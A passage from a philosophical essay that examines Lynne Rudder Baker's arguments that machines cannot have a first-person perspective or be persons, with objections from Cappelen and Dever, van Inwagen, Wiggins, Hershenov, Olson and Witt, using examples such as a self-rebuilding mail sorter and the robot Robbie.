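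The word "I" is even weaker evidence when it comes from a language model. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people use "I" correctly, so a model could become very good at producing such sentences just by learning their usual patterns. Even if a model correctly says which model it is, it may only be repeating a fact about a product, as Johnson repeats what he has read about J. Johnson.

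A better test would be more like the message to sorter 17. Researchers could change something inside a model, describe the altered system to it without saying which system it was, and see whether it recognised itself and adjusted its behaviour. They could give a second model the same description and a record of everything the first had written. If the first did much better, that would suggest it was using information about its own workings that wasn't available from outside.

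A good result would make it harder to claim that machines have no more of a first-person perspective than refrigerators do. It wouldn't refute premise 3, because Baker thinks no observable condition is enough for having that perspective, and a system might monitor its own states without thinking of them as its own. A bad result wouldn't establish the premise either, because it would apply to only one model and her claim is about all machines.

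### Whether action needs the first person

Others have attacked the second premise. Berkich prefers the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of intention. Roughly, you do one thing with the intention of doing another if you are in favour of the second, believe that the first will bring it about, and these attitudes cause your action in the right way. For example, suppose Smith boards a plane marked "London", intending to fly to England. The plane is actually going to London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England, so Smith gets where he meant to go only by accident.

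This account doesn't mention the first person, but Baker could reply that Smith must believe that *he himself* will get to England by boarding the plane. Berkich suggests that an agent may need only a belief about the thing that is in fact itself. The J. Johnson example is a problem for this suggestion. The farmer might want J. Johnson to recover his fortune and believe that J. Johnson could do so by walking into a certain bank. He might still stand outside that bank and not go in, because he doesn't realize that he is J. Johnson.

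Berkich has a better suggestion, that people often act without thinking about themselves at all. They believe that doing one thing will achieve another, so they do it. His example is a caveman called Thog, who would lose precious seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" before climbing. But Baker never said that intentions have to be explicit. Thog might have the intention without rehearsing it, since being disposed to think something takes no time.

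Berkich also discusses the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but they mapped the terrain, compared possible routes and chose one. He calls this the crudest sort of intention, and admits that showing a computer could have beliefs and desires at all would take further argument.

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, reject the second premise more directly. They describe a man, François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. We would normally say he ducks because he believes he himself is about to be shot and wants not to be. Cappelen and Dever think it can be enough that François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François won't be shot if François ducks. They claim only that some possible action works like this, not that all human action does.

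Cappelen and Dever's most relevant example is a robot called Robbie. It uses cameras, microphones and a GPS receiver to make a map of its surroundings. The map includes Robbie, but only as one more labelled object. To put a book on a table, Robbie finds the book nearest to that label, and its program moves its limbs until the gap between the two closes. This version of Robbie only follows commands, so they add goals in the form of maps of how things should be. When the world is close enough to one of these maps, Robbie acts to make the world match it. Cappelen and Dever can't see why this wouldn't be full-fledged action, even though Robbie has no thought about which object it is.

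Robbie can move the right arm without knowing which arm is its own because its wiring ensures that the right one moves. Cappelen and Dever think an agent doesn't have to represent everything its success depends on. For example, to catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to run so that a certain mathematical quantity stays constant, but he doesn't need any beliefs about that quantity.

Stephan Torre objects that beliefs without "I" can't explain why people with the same information act differently. If David's trousers catch fire while Susan is watching, both may believe that David is on fire and want him not to be. But David drops to the ground and rolls, while Susan runs for an extinguisher. Cappelen and Dever had said that only David is *able* to make David roll. Torre replies that even if Susan could make David roll by magic, she wouldn't do it if she didn't know she could.

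Cappelen and Dever answer that people sometimes do what they don't believe they can do, as when an exhausted runner finishes an ultramarathon she was sure she couldn't finish. So even if David didn't believe he could roll either, he might still roll. They think habit may explain the difference, since David is used to moving his own body and Susan isn't used to doing magic. This is plausible for rolling, but it doesn't explain J. Johnson outside the bank. He is used to walking through doors, but he won't walk through this one until he realises who he is.

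Even so, Robbie is a difficult case for Baker. The label on its map is connected to its limbs in a way that no other label is. If that connection makes the label a first-person representation, then a machine could have one, which casts doubt on premise 3. If it doesn't, premise 2 is in doubt unless Baker can explain why what Robbie does isn't action. Her most reasonable answer seems to be that Robbie acts only as a dog does, but she would then have to give up her claim that machines can't do anything intentionally.

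### Did Baker change her mind?

Baker wrote in 1981 that "a computer can never have a will of its own". In her 2009 paper on extended minds, she says that "perhaps in the distant future" only a machine will constitute a person. A person has a first-person perspective and can act, so the two statements look hard to reconcile. The later paper doesn't cite the earlier one.

One explanation is that she changed her mind, as she certainly did about some things. In 1981 she denied that animals were agents in anything like the way we are, but *Machine Intentions* reports that her later work credits dogs and infants with a minimal kind of agency that doesn't require any concept of oneself. The change matters for machines because a machine that couldn't think "I shall do it" might still be a minimal agent.

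Baker also seems to have become less strict about what a scientific theory could achieve. In 1981 she argued that nobody could specify observable conditions that would be enough for a first-person perspective. In her reply to Metzinger, she says that a third-person theory can at most hope to give necessary and sufficient conditions for *producing* first-person thoughts. She insists that this wouldn't eliminate such thoughts or replace them with third-person ones. She no longer treats the search for these conditions as a mistake, though she doesn't predict that anyone will find them.

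The other explanation is that the first paper is about programming a machine to have a perspective, whereas the second is about whether an inorganic body could support one. Baker wrote in 1981 that "whatever the genesis of the first-person perspective", it isn't an inference from premises that lack one. That leaves room for it to arise in some other way. In her 2009 paper, she also distinguishes processing information from acting, saying that brains do the processing that enables us to act, but people are the agents. She could say the same about a machine that constituted a person. The person would act in her own right, and the machine would act only by constituting her.

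This explanation fits her later view well, but not everything in the 1981 paper. There Baker considers whether better hardware might give computers the first-person perspective, and answers that third-person language will always be enough to describe their states. To reconcile this with the later paper, we have to take "computer" to mean a machine that only runs programs, and suppose that a fully bionic body would be something else.

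That distinction is hard to maintain. Baker thought a person could survive the gradual replacement of her organic parts. If each replacement for a piece of her brain ran a small program, programmed devices would together support her perspective, even though nobody had programmed the perspective itself.

Baker's doubts about whether anyone could program a first-person perspective are therefore compatible with her later view, but her claim that no computer could ever have one probably conflicts with it. Later, she was only uncertain whether anyone could build a person's body from scratch. That is a much more modest position, and nothing in the 1981 argument justifies a stronger one.

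## Objections from theories of what exists and what thinks

Baker assumes that robots really exist, and that a robot could be in the same place as a person without being that person. Some metaphysicians reject one or the other of these assumptions, for reasons unrelated to where a mental state gets its content. Many of their objections apply to human beings as well as machines.

### Whether there are any artifacts

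In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen asks when several objects make up a larger one. According to *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk* (1993), his answer is that several objects compose something if and only if their activity constitutes a life. On this view, the only material objects are living organisms and "simples", which have no parts. Some simples are arranged in the shape of a hammer, but there is no hammer. Nolan (2010) points out that the theory even excludes much of the human body, since you may have electrons or cells as parts, but not hands or a brain.

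On this view the mail sorter doesn't exist, so it can't believe anything. Van Inwagen can still find some truth in most of what we say about machines. As Baker explains, he would replace "This is the house that Jack built" with a sentence about "simples that were arranged housewise by Jack". If we say that the sorter lifted a letter, he can say that some simples lifted it together. But he denies that simples could *think* together, because he holds that a thought needs a single thinker. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to agree that a thought needs a thinker of some kind. If a computer could contain thinking that nothing was doing, so could a human being, and your own thoughts would be no evidence that you exist.

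Van Inwagen's conclusion is broader than that of the argument about derived content, but it doesn't support that argument. Step 1 is that an artifact's kind depends on its makers' intentions, and he thinks there are no artifacts. He also assumes that whether some objects compose a larger one depends only on their spatial and causal relations, not on a carpenter's intentions.

It also doesn't matter to him that somebody made the sorter. If chemists assembled a living cell from bottled ingredients, the cell would exist, and so would a child from Petersen's Person-o-Matic. The sorter that decays within days and keeps rebuilding itself from paper and string is a harder case. Olson describes a life, in van Inwagen's sense, as a process that takes in particles, gives them a complex biochemical form and later expels them in a degraded one. The decaying sorter does something very similar without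 the biochemistry. Anyone who uses that difference to deny that the sorter exists has to explain why the chemistry matters.

Baker replies with the example of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February 2003. On van Inwagen's view, no shuttle went out of existence, because there had never been one. Some simples stopped being arranged like a shuttle. Baker objects that van Inwagen can't take what we say about artifacts at face value, and that he has to treat the malfunction as a matter of how we describe the simples, since they obeyed the laws of physics throughout. She thinks that the world lost an object when Columbia broke up. She accepts that shuttles couldn't exist without minds but doesn't count this against their reality, because she thinks a test of reality that puts carburettors in the same category as after-images is a bad one.

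Van Inwagen could admit that he doesn't take such talk at face value, since that is the point of a paraphrase. Similarly, we don't mean it literally when we say that the sun has set. So Baker's reply identifies a drawback of van Inwagen's theory without showing that the theory is false. The drawback is serious, though, because most of us are surer that there are clocks than we could be of any theory about when things compose something. Noonan, in *There are more, or fewer, things than most of us think*, doubts that van Inwagen has proved that there are few or no artifacts. He thinks the argument does establish, given a plausible premise, that there are either far fewer or far more material things than we ordinarily believe.

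Van Inwagen's theory threatens Baker's account of human beings just as much. If he is right, we are organisms, and an organism constitutes nothing further. On his theory, if a woman gradually had every organic part of her body replaced, only simples would remain after the last operation, whereas Baker thinks she could end up with a bionic body.

### Wiggins on things that direct themselves

David Wiggins accepts that clocks and ships exist, but he thinks they differ in an important way from living things. In *Metaphysics and Biology*, a thesis on Wiggins's work, Ferner (2014) explains that a natural thing has what Wiggins calls a principle of activity. Because of natural laws, it behaves and develops in a characteristic way that we have to discover by investigating examples, as we did when we learned that tadpoles become frogs. A clock has only a principle of functioning, so if you know that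 clocks tell the time, you know what a clock is, whatever it has inside.

Wiggins uses "artefact" for anything that lacks a principle of activity. He says this leaves open whether people could produce natural things artificially, so a synthetic organism might not be an artefact in his sense, while a wasps' nest might be one. He thinks it is better to ask how far a particular artifact is from the clearest cases of substances (the basic things in the world that have properties) in its durability, its cohesion and how self-contained its principle of activity is. He advises against asking whether artifacts as a class are genuine substances.

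This allows some machines to be much more like organisms than others. Baker once gave a heat-seeking missile as an example of an artifact with its own principle of activity, because it steers itself. Ferner replies that Wiggins requires more than self-direction. A principle of activity in Wiggins's sense rests on laws of nature and can surprise us, and a missile has no hidden nature of this kind.

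That seems right about the missile but less clearly right about the mail sorter with the learning controller. The engineers built that controller, but they would have to study the sorter to find out that R now has more to do with hot motors than with full bins. Even then, they would learn only about that sorter and its copies. A second sorter might have learned something different, whereas a biologist who studies a few tadpoles learns how tadpoles in general develop. The decaying sorter comes closer to Wiggins's standard, because he describes organisms as renewing themselves by drawing on their surroundings. If it also grew and repaired itself according to laws its engineers had to discover, he would have little reason to class it with clocks.

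Near the end of *Sameness and Substance Renewed* (2001), Wiggins imagines surgeons transplanting organs on a massive scale. He thinks we would gradually stop conceiving of a person as a living being that determines its own ends, and start to think of a person as "something like an artefact" that was ours to repair, reshape or even reconceive. In a 1976 paper he goes further and says that, if such interference were taken to its limit, what we found would not be a person.

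Wiggins worries about who decides whether a person has survived. Suppose a ship's owner replaces its planks one by one, and somebody builds a second ship out of the old planks. Both ships have some claim to be the original, and Wiggins has suggested that the people who make and use ships will settle such questions as they come up. This is fine for ships, but it would be alarming if the people who made or used a person could decide in the same way whether that person had survived a repair.

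Baker could answer that the office decides, at most, whether it still has the same machine. Whether the same person is there depends on that person's first-person perspective. Even if the office also decided whether she survived, it would not decide her thoughts, just as the people in the two copied sorters could each have their own thoughts whether or not either was the original.

Wiggins's view also has consequences for human beings. Ferner notes that, on one reading of it, nobody can survive a heart transplant, because removing a vital organ dismantles the organism. Ferner advises Wiggins not to accept this. But Wiggins connects being a person so closely with being a human being that he would still have to reject Baker's claim that somebody could come to have an inorganic body. He objects to bodies that other people can rebuild as they like, whether those bodies were manufactured or born.

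### Two thinkers in one place

In the earlier example, a mail-sorting machine begins to constitute a person on its fortieth day of work. From then on, the machine and the person consist of the same atoms. If the person can use its circuits to think that a bin is full, it seems the machine can too, so there are two thinkers where we expected one.

Olson gives a version of this objection in which the computer and the thinker it supposedly constitutes have the same history. Suppose God creates a computer from nothing, already running a program that produces intelligence, and annihilates it a year later. If the computer constitutes a thinker, the two have the same physical properties, surroundings and past for the whole year. If the computer also thinks, there are two thinkers where there should be one. If it doesn't, it is a philosophical zombie, an unconscious thing physically identical to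 a conscious one. Olson argues that people who think organisms constitute us face the same choice, and that most of them are committed to the existence of a zombie for every human being.

Baker answers that the machine does think, but has its thoughts only derivatively, from the person. Hershenov, in *Problems with a Constitution Account of Persons*, compares this with a clay statue and the lump it is made of, which share one weight and so don't register twice on a scale. The person and her body likewise share one thought. Baker adds that when a person thinks "I am essentially a person", the "I" in the shared thought refers to the person, so her body is neither mistaken about itself nor left unsure which of the two it is.

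This avoids both the extra thinker and the zombie, but the comparison with weight is limited. We know that the lump has its weight in its own right because it would have weighed just as much if nobody had made it into a statue. We can't test first-person thoughts this way, because by Baker's definition of constitution, any machine in the right circumstances constitutes a person, so we will never find one that supports such thoughts without constituting a person. Her claim that the thoughts belong to the person, and that the machine has them only through the person, has to rest on her wider theory of what persons are.

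Hershenov grants for the sake of argument that Baker has dealt with the extra thinker. His objections concern unusual bodies. One pair of conjoined twins appears to be a single organism with two persons. If so, one body constitutes both of them, and two persons are in the same place at the same time. Philosophers since Locke have widely held that two things of the same kind can't be in one place. Hershenov recommends that Baker accept that they can, and points out that two roads can overlap for a stretch.

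Machines could make such cases common. Suppose the new sorter's controller switches between two programs a thousand times a second, and each program supports its own first-person perspective. One person believes the bin is full and the other believes it isn't. If the machine borrowed both beliefs, it would contradict itself, although neither person did. Baker would have to limit borrowing further, as Hershenov says she must for the twins. But two people sharing a machine would be no more mysterious than two people sharing a human body.

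Baker's opponents who reject constitution because they think that we simply *are* organisms seem to face a similar problem of an extra thinker. Hershenov describes a second pair of twins, who share a cerebrum but have separate brain stems and no other organs in common. They seem to be two organisms thinking the same thoughts.

Another of Hershenov's cases bears on machines with simpler minds. Suppose a patient has permanently lost self-consciousness but can still feel and think a little, and surgeons move her cerebrum into another body. Some thinking being seems to go with it. That being isn't the organism, which stays behind, and Hershenov argues that it can't be a person either, because no self-conscious being was left to move. He concludes that Baker needs a third thing, a sentient being, between the organism and the person. If he is right, a machine with a mind like a dog's would borrow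 its fear from a sentient being that it constituted. This would remove the odd result that a machine could own a simple mind but only borrow a sophisticated one. The drawback is that every human body would contain a sentient being in addition to the organism and the person.

### Where a thinking machine would end

Olson raises a further problem that is specific to artifacts. If a computer on a desk could think, some atoms would be parts of the thinker and others wouldn't, even if the boundary was vague. It isn't obvious whether the keyboard would be part of it. If human beings are organisms, we can say that your hands, unlike your gloves, are parts of you because they are involved in your biological life. An ordinary computer isn't alive, so we would need a different principle to determine which atoms are parts of the thinker.

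One possibility is that a thing is part of an artificial thinker only if it is directly involved in the thinking. Olson objects that the thinker would then be a thin, spidery object of metal and silicon weighing an ounce or two. If the same principle applied to each mental activity, no single thing could both see your face and remember your name, because seeing and remembering use different circuits.

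A more relaxed view is that many overlapping things all think the same thoughts. If there are far more material things than we ordinarily believe, one of them may consist of the sorter and a nearby shelf, and it would contain all the sorter's circuits. Which of these things we call the thinker would be a matter of convention. Olson replies that mental properties would then be very unlike mass or shape, which differ between a thing and the larger things that contain it. This might suggest that there is no real fact about what thinks.

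Olson is right to find both answers unattractive, but a machine's boundaries needn't depend on its thinking. If you are an organism, your toenails are parts of you even though they contribute nothing to your thoughts. The sorter's arm could likewise be part of the sorter because somebody attached it and it works together with the other parts. The engineers would then have helped determine the thinker's boundaries, but it wouldn't follow that they had helped determine what it thought.

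### Whether a thinker has to be a mental substance

Other critics argue that a first-person perspective presupposes a mental substance, something whose nature is to have a mind, so it can't be just a property that a body gives rise to. Without such a substance, they say, there would be nobody to have the perspective. They make the same point about content, since a belief has to be somebody's belief. If they are right, Baker can't explain what makes somebody a person without accepting the dualism she wanted to avoid.

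Baker can accept much of this. She agrees that a perspective must belong to someone, and she says it belongs to the person, who is a genuine thing and not a temporary condition of a body. To derive dualism from this, her critics need to show that the owner of a perspective can't consist of matter. The fact that every thought has a thinker doesn't show this, any more than the fact that every walk has a walker shows that walkers are immaterial.

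If they could show it, the result would apply to human beings first. It wouldn't exclude machines unless souls could be joined only to human bodies. Alan Turing considered this in his 1950 paper and replied that building thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does. According to Ferner, Locke thought it more probable that consciousness belongs to an immaterial soul, but saw no contradiction in God having made matter capable of thinking.

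### If being a person is only a phase

Baker can keep a machine distinct from the person it constitutes only if person is a primary kind. Tomasetta argues in *We Are Not, Fundamentally, Persons* that Baker's own principles rule this out. Baker holds that things of the same primary kind have the same persistence conditions, meaning they can survive the same changes. God, angels and immaterial souls, if they exist, are persons, as we are. But a soul could survive the disappearance of all bodies, and Baker says we couldn't, because each of us must always have a body of some sort.

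Baker was a Christian, so she could hardly reply that God isn't a person. In conversation she suggested to Tomasetta that what we can survive depends partly on our bodies. He finds it hard to reconcile this with the claim that we are fundamentally persons. He also points out that a human body couldn't exist in a world with no biological bodies. If her body helped to determine what Baker could survive, it seems she couldn't exist in such a world either, and then she could never have acquired a bionic body.

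Another reply to Tomasetta, suggested by a referee, is that person might be a general kind with narrower kinds under it, such as human person. Tomasetta answers that general kinds like mammal and artifact don't tell us what anything fundamentally is. But Baker could say that our primary kind is *embodied* person. That would separate us from God and souls, and it would include a person with a machine for a body, who would need a body just as we do. She would have to stop saying that person itself is a primary kind, but she could keep nearly everything she says about machines.

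In *Against Person Essentialism*, Olson and Witt (2020) object to a more basic part of her view, the claim that anything that is ever a person must be a person for as long as it exists. They use "person" for a being that is intelligent and self-conscious. Suppose your friend Sally develops such severe dementia that she is no longer self-conscious. If the claim is true, Sally no longer exists, and the woman in the nursing home is someone you have never met. Yet this woman has some of Sally's memories and tastes, because she has Sally's nervous system.

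A similar problem arises about the beginning of life. The foetus you grew from was conscious before it was self-conscious. It seems to exist now, as an adult with a healthy brain, so it should be able to think about itself as you do. Baker has to say that it can't, except in a borrowed way. As Olson and Witt understand her, her reason is that it could exist without being self-conscious. They reply that this doesn't explain anything. If we learned that whatever has mass has it essentially, we could infer that a photon, which isn't essentially massive, can't have mass, but we still wouldn't know what about light prevented it.

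Baker also argued that if we were persons only contingently, persons would have no "ontological significance". Olson and Witt think this just restates, in unflattering words, the view she is rejecting. In her sense of the phrase, lumberjacks have no ontological significance either, because someone who stops felling trees still exists.

Baker's later work makes Sally's case less troubling. Sally may keep a rudimentary first-person perspective, and Baker counts infants with such a perspective as persons, so she could count Sally as one too. But this doesn't answer the stronger half of the objection, because it doesn't explain why the organism can't have first-person thoughts in its own right.

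If "person" names a phase, as "physician" does, then nothing new came into existence on the sorter's fortieth day. The sorter itself became a person, and its beliefs about bins would be its own. Olson thinks this is the best account of what an artificial thinker would be, because the hardware is the obvious candidate for what does the thinking. On this account, a desktop computer that ran the right program for an hour would be intelligent for that hour and then stop being intelligent.

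On this account, erasing the program would leave the machine without a mind, but it wouldn't destroy anybody. If engineers moved all the data from one machine to another, the thinker wouldn't move with it, and the second machine would wrongly seem to remember having been the first. Olson says similar things about us, since he thinks we are organisms. If surgeons put your brain in his head, he would be getting a new brain rather than you getting a new body.

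Olson and Witt also consider a compromise, on which a thing with a mind can gain or lose particular mental powers but must always have some. This would let Sally survive. But every organism we know of starts out with no mental powers, so no organism could think, and neither could a machine that existed before anyone switched it on. In both cases the thinker would again have to be something other than the body.

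If the machine itself can be the thinker, Baker can no longer say that the thing with the beliefs is different from the thing whose nature depends on its makers. A defender of the argument about derived content might welcome this. But the sorter's kind would still depend on its engineers as it did before day forty, when its weight was already its own. The defender would still need steps 2 and 3 to show that the sorter's beliefs got their content from the engineers, and van Inwagen, Wiggins, Olson and Witt give no new support for either step.
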